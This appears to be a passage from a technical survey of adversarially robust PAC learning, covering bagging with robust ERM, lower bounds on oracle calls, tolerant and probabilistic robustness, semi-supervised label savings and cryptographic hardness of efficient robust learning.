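We can bound the number of voters needed by swapping the roles of inputs and hypotheses. Each hypothesis h becomes a data point, and each input z becomes a classifier that gives h the label h(z). By definition, these classifiers have VC dimension d*. The N voters are then a random sample of data points, and the share of them that output 1 at z is a sample average, so uniform convergence applies as in ordinary learning. With order (d* + log(1/δ))/τ² voters, the share is within τ of its value in the full vote at every input simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bagging only needs a fixed τ such as 1/8, so order d* + log(1/δ) voters are enough.

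Robust learning in general needs at least d* calls, but the number needed in ordinary PAC learning does not depend on d*. The test input there is random, so a vote among a few predictors can be unrepresentative at some inputs as long as those inputs are rare. Larsen's 2023 analysis of bagging used order log m calls to ERM, and three are now known to be enough.

### Why d* − 1 calls can fail

The theorem reads:

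For every d and m, there are a perturbation map and a finite collection of classes, each with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, for which d* − 1 calls to RERM are not enough to guarantee low robust risk from m examples. For any learner that has m examples and makes at most d* − 1 calls, there is a class in the collection and a realizable distribution on which its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

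The learner may be improper and randomised. It can evaluate the hypotheses RERM returns on any input, but it has no description of H, which could be any class in the collection. A learner with a full description of H could compute RERM's outputs without calling it, so counting calls would be meaningless.

Let B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1. Every input in the main part of the construction has a default label, +1 or −1, and a list of at most B hypotheses that give it the opposite label. All other hypotheses give it the default label. There is an input for every combination of default label and list.

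The class cannot shatter d + 1 inputs, because that would require 2B + 2 hypotheses that each of those inputs splits evenly, B + 1 against B + 1, and each input has at most B exceptions. However we label any 2B + 1 hypotheses, at most B of them are in the minority, and some input has exactly that minority as its exceptions, so the dual VC dimension is at least 2B + 1. Similar arguments show that the VC dimension is exactly d and the dual VC dimension is exactly d*.

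Each example is generated from a label y, chosen by a coin toss, and a random set A of hypotheses. The adversary may use any input whose default label is y and whose exceptions all belong to A. A hypothesis makes a robust error exactly when it belongs to A. One hypothesis, the *target*, is never in A, so its robust risk is zero. Every other hypothesis is in A with probability 1 − 1/(1000d*), so its robust risk is almost 1.

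The correct label is the default at every input the adversary can use. Among any d* = 2B + 1 different hypotheses, at most B depart from the default at any one input, so their majority vote solves the problem even if the target is not among them.

One hypothesis fewer is not enough. Take d = 1, where d* = 3 and each input has at most one exception, and suppose two calls to RERM return f₁ and f₂. Two of the inputs are:

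| | u: default +1, exception f₁ | v: default −1, exception f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| every other hypothesis, including the target | +1 | −1 |

Each returned hypothesis gives u and v the same label, so the learner cannot use these hypotheses to tell u from v, although the correct labels are opposite. A third hypothesis would distinguish the two inputs. For general d, we can split up to 2B returned hypotheses into two lists of at most B, and use one list as the exceptions of u and the other as the exceptions of v. With 2B + 1 hypotheses, one list would contain more than B.

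The learner must also have no other way to recognise u and v. Montasser therefore makes many copies of the inputs, called blocks, and shuffles each block with its own secret permutation. The classes in the collection differ only in these permutations. There are more than 1,000 blocks for every training example, so a test example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen. Even given the two positions that hold u and v in that block, the learner cannot determine which is which, because swapping them leaves the values of the returned hypotheses unchanged.

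Improper learning does not help with this. Whatever the learner does with the returned hypotheses, its final classifier gives each of the two positions a fixed label. The adversary uses u if y is +1 and v if y is −1, and both are available whenever A contains all the returned hypotheses, which it very probably does. To be correct, the classifier must label a position +1 if it holds u and y is +1, and −1 if it holds v and y is −1. These two cases are equally likely, and any fixed label is wrong in one of them. Over both positions, the classifier fails in two of the four equally likely combinations of y and the order of u and v, so its robust risk is about 1/2.

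RERM could still reveal the answer in two ways. First, it could return the target itself. To make this unlikely, Montasser makes the class so large that, on average, at least 1,000d* hypotheses make no robust errors on the sample. Given the data, each of them is equally likely to be the target, so d* − 1 calls return it with probability below 1/1000.

RERM could also break ties in a way that depends on the secret permutations, and its answers would then carry information about them. But each answer is only one of the K hypotheses in the class, so all the answers together carry at most (d* − 1)·log(K + 1) units of information. There are so many blocks that this reveals almost nothing about the order of u and v in a typical block.

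After allowing for both leaks, the expected robust risk is still above 0.49. If p is the probability that the risk exceeds 1/5, then 0.49 ≤ p + (1 − p)/5, so p is at least 0.36.

The theorem shows that no sample size is enough for every class of VC dimension d if the learner makes fewer than d* calls. It does not show that any particular class always needs d* calls, because the classes grow with the sample size m. For d = 1 and m = 10, each class has about 1.8 × 10^38 hypotheses. With only two more examples, the expected number of wrong hypotheses that fit the sample falls below 1/(1000d*), and a single RERM call almost certainly returns the target. Particular classes can be much easier, and for halfspaces under norm balls one call is enough.

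### Using only a non-robust learner

RERM is a demanding requirement, and many developers have only an ordinary learning algorithm. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) builds a robust learner that uses any such algorithm as a black box. The learner requires the perturbation sets of the training inputs, each of which must contain at most k points.

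The construction applies boosting at two levels. The inner level imitates RERM on a small dataset. It lists every perturbation of every example and boosts the ordinary learner until a vote is correct on the whole list, which takes order log(mk) rounds. The outer level runs the boosting part of the 2019 algorithm, with this imitation in place of RERM, for another order log(mk) rounds. In total the learner makes order

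(log m + log k)² + log(1/δ)

calls. The number of examples does not depend on k. It is of order d·d*²/ε up to logarithms, where d and d* now describe the set of hypotheses that the ordinary learner can return. As a reduction of this kind, the 2018 method of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour needs order k log² k calls.

Some dependence on k, the number of points in a perturbation set, is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues prove that at least log k / log(2/ε) calls can be necessary, even if the ordinary learner's hypotheses have VC dimension 1 and there are as many as k⁹/8 training examples. In their proof, the ordinary learner has a sequence of hypotheses that ends in the target, and each one corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's mistakes. When called, it returns the first hypothesis in the sequence with error at most ε on the data it receives. This is a valid PAC learner,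 but it gives the robust learner as little information as possible. The robust learner cannot predict where the remaining mistakes are, so each call may advance only one step along the sequence. Some mistakes therefore remain until (ε/2)^T·k falls below 1, where T is the number of calls.

For the earlier example of 32-by-32 colour images, where k can be 17^3072, the lower bound at ε = 0.05 is about 2,400 calls and the upper bound is of order 76 million. Using bagging for the outer level would reduce the dependence on k from log² k to log k, because bagging needs order d* log d* imitated RERM calls for fixed δ, and each takes order log(mk) calls to the ordinary learner. For images, a bigger obstacle than the number of calls is that the inner level also has to handle a list of up to mk perturbations.

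### Using only an attack procedure

Sometimes nobody can write down U, for example when it should contain every image that a person cannot distinguish from the original. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) replaces knowledge of U with a *perfect attack oracle*. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is robustly correct on the example or returns a perturbation that the classifier mislabels. Defending against several kinds of perturbation at once only requires running a separate attack for each kind.

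The paper's simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, combines the attack oracle with an *online learner*, which receives examples one at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake. CycleRobust goes through the training set, attacking the current classifier on each example. When an attack succeeds, the algorithm gives the perturbed example and its correct label to the online learner. It stops after a complete pass in which every attack fails, so the final classifier has no robust errors on the sample.

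How long this takes depends on the *Littlestone dimension* of H, written lit(H), which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best online learner when some hypothesis in H fits all the labels. At most lit(H) attacks can succeed, so CycleRobust makes about m·lit(H) attack calls. The algorithm is also a stable compression scheme that keeps at most lit(H) training examples, so on the order of (lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough in the realizable setting.

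The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than d. Thresholds on the real line have d = 1 but infinite lit(H), because an opponent can keep choosing a point between the largest input known to have label 1 and the smallest known to have label 0, then declare the learner's answer wrong. If a computer stores the threshold in 32 bits, lit(H) is 32. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, CycleRobust then needs on the order of 730 examples and 23,000 attack calls, of which at most 32 succeed.

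Some dependence on lit(H) is also unavoidable. For the 32-bit thresholds, Montasser and colleagues show that a learner can need at least about 16 attack calls, even if it knows the distribution D exactly. In their proof, the perturbation map is one of billions, and the learner has to identify it from the oracle's answers. For a general class, their lower bound is only of order log log lit(H). This still means that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle, for every perturbation map, exactly when lit(H) is finite.

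The number of examples does not have to grow with lit(H). Montasser and colleagues used CycleRobust for the RERM step in their 2019 compression learner, which reduces the number of examples to order d·d*²/ε up to logarithms. The learner then makes about 2^(d²·d*²)·lit(H) attack calls, ignoring logarithms and constants in the exponent. With d = 3 and d* = 15, that is about 10^610 times lit(H). In 2026 Montasser pointed out that bagging reduces the number of calls to a polynomial in d and d* times lit(H), because it runs RERM on only a few subsamples and needs no list of perturbation patterns.

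For the agnostic setting, the 2021 paper shows that a weighted vote of online learners reaches a robust risk of 2R* + ε with order m² attack calls, where R* is again the best robust risk in H. A reduction to the realizable setting improves this to R* + ε, but it needs about 2^m·lit(H) calls.

Real attacks can miss perturbations that would succeed. For an attack procedure that does not adapt over time, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that needs order lit(H) examples and calls, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε and δ. Its guarantee covers future attacks by the same procedure. The true robust risk may be much higher, because a better attack may find perturbations that this one always misses.

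### Votes of adversarially trained networks

The obvious experiment is to train many networks adversarially on random subsamples and combine their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave to future work whether this would improve robustness on new data or reduce robust overfitting.

Such a vote would only partly match the theory. The proofs assume that each voter is correct on every perturbation of its own training examples. Schmidt and colleagues' networks came close to this on CIFAR10, but only as measured by a particular attack. The number of voters is a bigger problem. Training on the order of d* networks of this size could be far from practical, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a vote of five or ten.

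Each voter would also train on less data, because Montasser's bootstrap samples contain on average about 40% of the training examples, or roughly 20,000 of CIFAR10's 50,000 images. Voting would have to make up for that loss. Researchers would have to attack the vote as a whole to test whether it does, because attacking the networks individually doesn't measure how often half of them fail at the same perturbation.

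## Weaker goals that allow simpler or proper learners

One RERM call can replace the d* calls of bagging if the learner has a slightly easier target. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* that the usual target is somewhat arbitrary. We may believe that small changes to an image should not change its label, but we rarely know exactly how small, so the radius r of the perturbation balls is partly a guess.

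They therefore compare the learner with a hypothesis that faces a stronger adversary. Let U(x) be the ball of radius r around x and V(x) the ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. The learner has to achieve

R_U(output) ≤ (lowest R_V in H) + ε.

In the earlier threshold example, one threshold has robust risk zero against any adversary with a radius below 1. With r = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the larger radius is 0.99, so the target robust risk is still zero. If γ is instead 1/3, the larger radius is 1.2, and the learner may return a classifier with robust risk 0.2 even though a threshold with robust risk zero exists at radius 0.9.

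### One RERM call and a local vote

RERM-and-Smooth, a learner from Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, has two steps:

1. Run RERM once on the training sample, with the larger balls V(x), to get a hypothesis h in H.
2. Give each test input z the label that h gives to most of the ball of radius γr around z.

On the class that no proper learner can robustly learn, with balls as perturbation sets, RERM may return a hypothesis that fails near many unseen centres. But each failure is at a single private point, which has no volume, so the local vote outputs +1 there. The smoothed classifier therefore has zero robust risk on all the distributions on which proper learners fail.

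In other classes, the errors of h may fill whole regions. Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. This ball lies inside V(x) and makes up a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of its volume, so h is wrong on at least half that fraction of V(x).

Finitely many points are enough to detect an error region of that size. For any share η, VC theory gives a *net* of order d/η points in V(x), up to logarithms, such that every hypothesis that is wrong on a share η of the ball is wrong on at least one point of the net. The net acts as a finite perturbation set. If it has k points, the robust loss class for the net has VC dimension of order d log k, and here log k is only of order log d + n log(1 + 1/γ).

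Uniform convergence therefore holds for errors on the net. If some hypothesis in H has zero risk under V, RERM's choice makes no errors on the nets of the training examples. With high probability it then makes none on the nets of all but an ε fraction of new examples, and the smoothed classifier is robustly correct on those. Ignoring further logarithms, the learner needs order

(d(log d + n log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε

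examples. The net appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to build it.

In practice, the learner can only estimate the majority in a small ball by labelling random points in it, and this estimate is unreliable when the vote is close. Replacing "half" with "a quarter" in the proof solves this but requires a net about twice as large. For all but an ε fraction of examples, h is then wrong on less than a quarter of every relevant small ball. If the learner draws its points after the adversary has chosen z, 37 points give the correct majority with probability at least 99%.

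The 2022 paper also analysed perturb-and-smooth, a method that needs less computation and resembles common practice. It randomly perturbs each training input, trains an ordinary learner on the perturbed inputs, and smooths the result. Its sample bound is exponential in n because ordinary training controls only the average fraction of each ball that h gets wrong. For h to rarely be wrong on half of a small ball inside the larger one, this average must be far below the small ball's share of the larger ball's volume, which shrinks exponentially with n. RERM avoids this problem by leaving no errors in the training balls.

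The table compares the two methods with bagging for d = 10, d* = 2,047, n = 100, γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, in the realizable case and without constant factors.

| Learner | Target | Examples | Training calls | Final predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | best risk at radius 1.1r | 10^106 | 1 ordinary ERM | one smoothed hypothesis |
| RERM-and-Smooth | best risk at radius 1.1r | 49,000 | 1 RERM | one smoothed hypothesis |
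| Bagging | best risk at radius r | 290 | 2,052 RERM | vote of 2,052 hypotheses |

Reducing the tolerance raises the bound for RERM-and-Smooth only a little, to 93,000 at γ = 0.01. The input dimension has a larger effect. The bound is 1.5 million for n = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image.

When Ashtiani and colleagues proposed tolerance, the best general bound without it was exponential in d, so tolerance also reduced the number of examples needed. Bagging now needs fewer examples without tolerance, but tolerance still allows a single training call and a simpler predictor. In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues asked whether the dependence on n could disappear for γ = 1. Bagging settles this question for the number of examples, but not for learners that make only one call.

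In online learning, where the examples need not be random, some dependence on the dimension of the input space is unavoidable. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) compares an online learner's mistakes on unperturbed inputs with the best hypothesis's robust errors in balls of a fixed radius. Over T rounds, the learner's mistakes exceed those robust errors by at most √(T·d·log(eN/d)) on average, where N is the number of balls needed to cover the input space. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, with radius 0.01 and T = 10,000, the bound is 222 extra mistakes. If the best hypothesis's errors were also counted only on unperturbed inputs, an opponent could force a mistake in every round, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. In n dimensions, log N grows in proportion to n, and every input space with a distance has some class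 for which the bound is tight.

### Noisy data and "almost proper" outputs

In the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues change both steps. They lay a grid over the input space so that every input is within γr of a grid point. RERM counts an error on (x, y) exactly when h is wrong at a grid point within (1 + γ)r of x. The final classifier gives each input h's label at the nearest grid point. If this classifier is wrong at some z in U(x), then h is wrong at a grid point within γr of z. That point is within (1 + γ)r of x, so RERM counts the error.

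This version needs on the order of (d·n·(log n + log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. But RERM has to work with the grid points in each ball, and their number grows exponentially with n.

The original two steps also work in the agnostic setting, by an argument that Raman and colleagues call *sandwich uniform convergence*. On every example, the robust error of the smoothed classifier under U is at most the net error of h, which is at most the robust error of h under V. Only the middle quantity has to converge uniformly. Let h be RERM's choice and g the best hypothesis under V. For a large enough sample, with high probability,

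robust risk of smoothed h ≤ true net error of h

≤ sample net error of h + ε/2

≤ sample error of h under V + ε/2

≤ sample error of g under V + ε/2

≤ true error of g under V + ε.

The last step involves only one hypothesis, g, so it holds even if the robust loss class for V has infinite VC dimension. RERM-and-Smooth therefore doesn't need a grid in the agnostic setting, but its sample size must be proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

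Ashtiani and colleagues describe these outputs as "almost proper". The learner stores one hypothesis h from H and gives each input a label that h gives to some point within γr of it. For some classes, the output stays in H. Smoothing leaves a halfspace unchanged because most of a ball lies on the same side of a flat boundary as its centre. An interval on the line also stays the same if its length is at least γr, but a shorter one becomes empty.

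### Proper learning can still fail

The 2025 paper also proves that tolerance alone does not make proper learning possible:

For every radius r, dimension n and limit g > 0, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can tolerantly learn for any γ between 0 and g, even if the best risk under V is zero.

The construction adapts the one from 2019. It places N centres on a line, more than 2(1 + g)r apart, so that even the larger balls do not overlap. Each hypothesis has its own prime number p. Near every centre x_i where it is meant to fail, it mislabels the points x_i + r/p, x_i + r/p², x_i + r/p³ and so on. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two hypotheses mislabel the same point and the VC dimension is 1.

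The mislabelled points get arbitrarily close to the centre, so a hypothesis that fails on x_i fails at every radius, and its robust risks under U and V are equal. Enlarging the balls for the benchmark or shrinking them for the learner therefore makes no difference.

The rest of the proof follows the 2019 argument. Each hypothesis fails on half of the N centres, and the data are uniform over some other half. After N/4 examples, each unseen centre is in the distribution's support with probability at least 1/3, so a proper learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/3 on one of these distributions. As in the 2019 argument, the full class combines blocks of all sizes. Each hypothesis must also mislabel the centres of the other blocks, but the published proof omits this condition.

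### Regular classes

Smoothing is unnecessary if the hypotheses in H have no isolated errors to begin with. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* calls a class *α-regular* if it meets the following condition:

For every h in H and every input x, some ball of radius α contains x and gets a single label from h.

The ball need not be centred at x, so points on a boundary can satisfy the condition. Halfspaces are regular for every α. So are classifiers with smooth boundaries that neither bend too sharply nor come too close to themselves. The class in the last theorem is not regular, because its hypotheses mislabel single points. Axis-aligned rectangles are not regular either, because no ball inside a rectangle reaches its corners.

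The paper allows perturbation sets of any shape and measures tolerance as a distance t. The benchmark is evaluated against perturbations to any point within t of U(x). If h is wrong at a point z in U(x), then by regularity it is wrong on a whole ball of radius α that contains z. When t is at least 2α, this ball lies inside the enlarged set and contains a point of a finite net with spacing about α. The rest of the proof is the same as for RERM-and-Smooth, except that h is already good enough, so the learner is proper.

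The paper's learner, TolRERM, enlarges the perturbation sets by a random distance of at most t and runs RERM once. The random distance protects the proof against a sudden jump in the best risk at one particular distance. For regular classes, the learner needs order

d·n·log(nD/(εδt))/ε²

examples in the agnostic setting, where D is the largest diameter of any U(x). The sandwich argument makes the random choice unnecessary, because RERM can use the full distance t. Raman and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed enlargement.

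TolRERM still works for classes that are not regular if the robust loss class for balls of a fixed radius has finite VC dimension. That VC dimension then replaces d in the bound. TolRERM always needs RERM or some other detailed access to U. A learner that can only draw random points from the perturbation sets may need order (D/t)^n draws.

Without tolerance, regularity does not guarantee proper learning. The paper shows this for halfspaces whose boundary lies within a distance W of the origin. In the plane, every line in the class cuts a circle centered at the origin with radius slightly larger than W, so every classifier labels some small arc of the circle +1.

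The circle is divided into one arc for each set of m out of 3m examples, which gives three arcs when m = 1 and fifteen when m = 2. The adversary can move the i-th example to any point in an arc whose set contains i. Every example is labeled −1, so a classifier that labels any part of an arc +1 fails on all m examples in that arc's set. For every set, some classifier fails on exactly the examples in that set. These are the error patterns of the 2019 construction, so no proper learner succeeds with m examples.

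The limit W is essential. A halfspace with a more distant boundary could label the whole circle −1 and be correct on every example.

With tolerance, TolRERM learns this class for any perturbation sets, but it succeeds in this example mainly because tolerance makes the benchmark very weak. If the arcs have equal length and m is large, many arcs lie within distance t of any point on the circle, and together their sets contain almost all the examples. Each halfspace then fails on nearly every example under the enlarged sets, so the best risk is close to 1 and the guarantee is very easy to meet.

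### Averaging over perturbations

Another way to weaken the goal is to change the loss. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loss that counts an example x as a failure only if the probability that h mislabels a random perturbation of x exceeds a chosen level ρ. The perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as a random shift of limited length.

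The earlier theorem of Raman and colleagues shows that proper learning can still fail under this loss. They also found a large family of losses for which ERM always works:

| Loss on an example | Can a proper learner always learn classes of finite VC dimension? |
|---|---|
| 1 if any perturbation causes an error | no |
| 1 if p > ρ, otherwise 0 | no |
| p/ρ, but at most 1 | yes, by ERM |
| p | yes, by ERM |

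The losses in the last two rows change gradually with p, while the loss in the second row jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ. If the slope of the loss is at most L, minimising it on the sample works with order

(d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples. For the loss in the third row L is 1/ρ, so reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by more than 100.

This works because the errors of h are ordinary errors when the same shift is applied to every input in the sample. The VC dimension d therefore limits how far the error rate of any hypothesis in H on the shifted sample can be from its expected value. The average of p over the sample is the average of these error rates over all shifts, so its gap from its expected value is no larger than the gap for a typical shift. A loss with slope L can increase the gap by at most a factor of L. The argument fails for the usual adversary, which can choose a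 different shift for each example after seeing h.

Finite VC dimension is not always necessary for these losses. Consider the class of all hypotheses that label finitely many points 1 and all others 0. This class can shatter any finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a random shift from a continuous distribution almost never lands on a point labeled 1, so all the hypotheses have the same average loss and any of them is optimal.

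Robey and colleagues hoped that ignoring rare perturbations would reduce both the data needed and the loss of accuracy that often comes with adversarial training. They proved that less data suffices for particular classes, but the theorem of Raman and colleagues shows that this does not hold for proper learning in general.

Robey and colleagues trained networks to have a low loss on the worst share ρ of randomly drawn perturbations. On CIFAR10, their network classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly. For 88.6% of the images, it was correct on at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network. But its accuracy fell to 0.7% when they used a standard attack to search for a harmful perturbation, while a network trained adversarially against that attack reached 47.1%.

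High-dimensional geometry helps explain this large difference. A random perturbation from a ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions moves an input by only about r/55 in any given direction. A flat boundary 0.042r from the input therefore leaves 99% of perturbations on the correct side, but an adversary who knows the direction of the boundary can cross it using about 4% of the permitted distance. Correctness on most perturbations may be a reasonable goal for random noise, but it gives almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

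### Comparing with a stricter standard

Proper learning under the loss with a jump becomes possible if the benchmark is stricter than the learner's own test. Raman and colleagues test the learner at level ρ but compare it with the best hypothesis at a lower level ρ*. The learner minimises the number of sample examples on which p exceeds ρ*, and needs order

(d·log(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε))/(ρ − ρ*)² + log(1/δ))/ε²

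examples. The proof is another sandwich. Consider a loss that rises in a straight line from 0 at p = ρ* to 1 at p = ρ. It always lies between the two losses with jumps, and its slope is finite, so it converges uniformly.

The required sample size grows quickly as the two levels approach each other. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and ρ* = 0.01, the bound is about 2 million examples for a test level of ρ = 0.11 and about 300 million for ρ = 0.02.

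On the hard class for level ρ, this relaxation also works by weakening the benchmark. Every hypothesis in that class mislabels a share ρ of each ball, so at the stricter level ρ* they all fail on every centre and the lowest risk in the class is 1.

The comparison is more informative when the benchmark is the usual robust risk. Raman and colleagues prove that ordinary RERM, which tries to avoid every robust error, satisfies

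(probability that p > ρ for RERM's hypothesis) ≤ (lowest robust risk in H) + ε

with order (d·log(1/(ρε))/ρ² + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. This holds for every distribution over the perturbations, even one the learner does not know. In the realizable setting, RERM's hypothesis is therefore wrong on at most a share ρ of the perturbations for all but an ε fraction of examples. Even on classes where RERM has high robust risk, enough data makes its errors rare among random perturbations.

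### Saving labels with unlabelled data

A learner may also have plenty of inputs but few labels. In ordinary PAC learning, unlabelled inputs do not reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case. In robust learning they can reduce it greatly, as in the class of touching balls. Every hypothesis in that class gives x_i the label +1 and x_i′ the label −1, so in the realizable setting the input determines the label. The learner does not know which of the two inputs in each pair occurs, and unlabelled data provide this information.

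*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* turns this observation into a general method called GRASS. It works as follows in the realizable setting:

1. For each hypothesis, mark every input x on which it is not constant over U(x), and count a marked input as an error whatever its label.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with low ordinary error from this marked class.
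3. Label the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the newly labelled sample, and return its output.

The marks reduce the number of labels needed because a marked input does not count toward shattering a set. The VC dimension of the marked class is the VC_U dimension, written v, which may be much smaller than d. Up to logarithmic factors, step 2 needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε labels. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with Euclidean balls of radius 0.1, v is about 100 in any dimension, whereas d is 3,073 when n = 3,072.

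The classifier h₁ may have high robust risk, because step 2 considers only unperturbed inputs. But if it mislabels at most an ε/3 fraction of them, the perfect hypothesis in H has robust risk at most ε/3 on the data from step 3. If the learner in step 4 comes within ε/3 of this, its output has robust risk at most 2ε/3 on those data. Correcting the wrong labels adds at most another ε/3, so the total is at most ε.

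Step 4 can use any agnostic robust learner. With the 2019 compression learner, the number of unlabelled inputs is of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner lowers this number to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best risk on the relabelled data is at most ε/3.

Both learners are improper, and unlabelled data alone cannot make proper learning possible for every class. But if the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, it can discard unsuitable hypotheses and learn properly, like the earlier learner with an oracle. The remaining hypotheses form a class of VC dimension at most v, so the number of labels the learner needs depends on v rather than d.

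With noisy data, saving labels weakens the guarantee. Before step 4, h₁ may already err with probability up to about R*, the best robust risk in H. The best hypothesis may therefore have robust risk 2R* on the relabelled data, and returning to the true labels can add another R*. GRASS guarantees only a robust risk of at most 3R* + ε, using on the order of v/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. If R* is 0.1, the learned classifier may have robust risk slightly above 0.3.

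Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Even if a learner knows the input distribution, it needs at least order σ/ε² labels to reach R* + ε, where σ is the robust shattering dimension, and σ can be infinite when v is zero. With only order v/ε² labels, no learner can guarantee a multiple of R* smaller than 3/2 for every class. The paper left open which factor between 3/2 and 3 is best possible.

### A simpler method with tolerance

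Ashtiani and colleagues use tolerance to avoid the one-inclusion graph needed to learn the marked class in step 2. In the realizable case, their learner tries every labelling of the N unlabelled inputs and runs RERM on each with the larger balls V. It keeps each hypothesis that makes no robust errors on its labelling. The learner then uses the labelled examples only to choose among these candidates. It discretises the chosen one on the same kind of grid as before, and the output is again almost proper.

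Each candidate gives a single label to the whole ball V(x) around each of the N unlabelled inputs, so there are at most about (eN/v)^v candidates, where v is now the VC_U dimension for the larger balls. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, choosing among them takes order v log N labels, again up to logarithms. The number N is of order (d·n·(log n + log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Trying every labelling takes 2^N calls to RERM, or about 10^301 for N = 1,000. The learner could instead extend the labellings one input at a time, dropping any partial labelling that no hypothesis robustly fits. For v = 3 and N = 1,000, this takes about 10^12 calls, still a very large number.

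In the agnostic version, even the best candidate may make robust errors, so the learner cannot discard every hypothesis that makes one. When two candidates agree on every unlabelled input where both are robust, the learner keeps the one that is robust on more of the unlabelled inputs. Suppose the best candidate has risk R and the learner keeps another instead. The kept candidate can fail only where it is not robust or where the best candidate fails. Each of these events has probability at most about R, so the kept candidate's risk is at most about 2R. The published theorem gives the weaker factor of 3 because its proof counts twice the inputs where the best candidate is not robust.

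## Robust learning in polynomial time

Counting RERM calls ignores how long each call takes. An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Even one RERM call can take longer than that. Under common cryptographic assumptions, there are tasks for which ordinary learning is efficient and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find one.

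### Tasks that are hard only with an adversary

In such tasks, an easy clue reveals the label, but the adversary can erase it and leave the learner with a difficult problem. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose the generator turns s bits into 2s bits. An input with label 0 is the bit 0 followed by an output of the generator, and an input with label 1 is the bit 1 followed by 2s random bits.

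Without an adversary, a classifier can label every example correctly by reading the first bit. But the adversary can set that bit to 0, and the classifier must then distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. With unlimited time, it could compare the string with the outputs of all 2^s seeds. An efficient learner cannot do this, whatever form its classifier takes, so improper learning does not help.

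The generator in this task is secure if factoring large numbers is hard. It also has a trapdoor, a secret that lets anyone who knows it recognise the outputs efficiently. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, although no efficient learner can find it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that this classifier can handle only a few changed bits, because it undoes the changes by trying every possibility. For s = 256, there are about 22 million ways to change three of the 512 bits, and more than 10^35 ways to change 20.

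Degwekar and colleagues remove this limit with error-correcting codes, and they assume only that one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they can be used to build a pseudorandom function f, whose values look random to anyone without its secret key. Each input consists of the label y followed by an error-correcting encoding of a random string u and the bit f(u) + y, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Anyone with the key can correct the adversary's changes, compute f(u) and recover y. A learner sees the values of f only at the strings in its sample, so it can do no better than guess the label of a new input once the adversary has erased the first bit.

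This task has one robust classifier for each key, so if keys have s bits, there are 2^s classifiers. A single RERM call on O((s + log(1/δ))/ε) examples would therefore learn the task, and the only obstacle is the time RERM needs.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves a separation without unproven assumptions, but only for *statistical query* algorithms. Such an algorithm queries the average of a function of x and y over the distribution and receives an answer that is correct up to a small error, but it never sees individual examples. Support vector machines, stochastic gradient descent and most other standard methods fit this description.

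Their construction takes a Gaussian distribution in n dimensions and plants two well-separated distributions, one for each label, in a random subspace. Many of their moments match those of a Gaussian, so the answer to each statistical query reveals very little about where the subspace is. A linear classifier is enough for ordinary learning, and a polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning. But a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn robustly, even when the perturbations are very small and the answers are exponentially precise. The published version, by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), includes both this task and the cryptographic one.

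| Task | Robust classifier | Basis of the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted distributions | tolerates any chosen constant distance | none needed, but covers only statistical query algorithms |
| Generator with a trapdoor | efficient for a constant number of changed bits | factoring is hard |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | efficient for up to an eighth of the bits | one-way functions exist |
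| Noisy parities | efficient for order √L of L bits | learning parity with noise is hard |
| Functions hard on average | exists, but no efficient one does | no cryptographic assumption |

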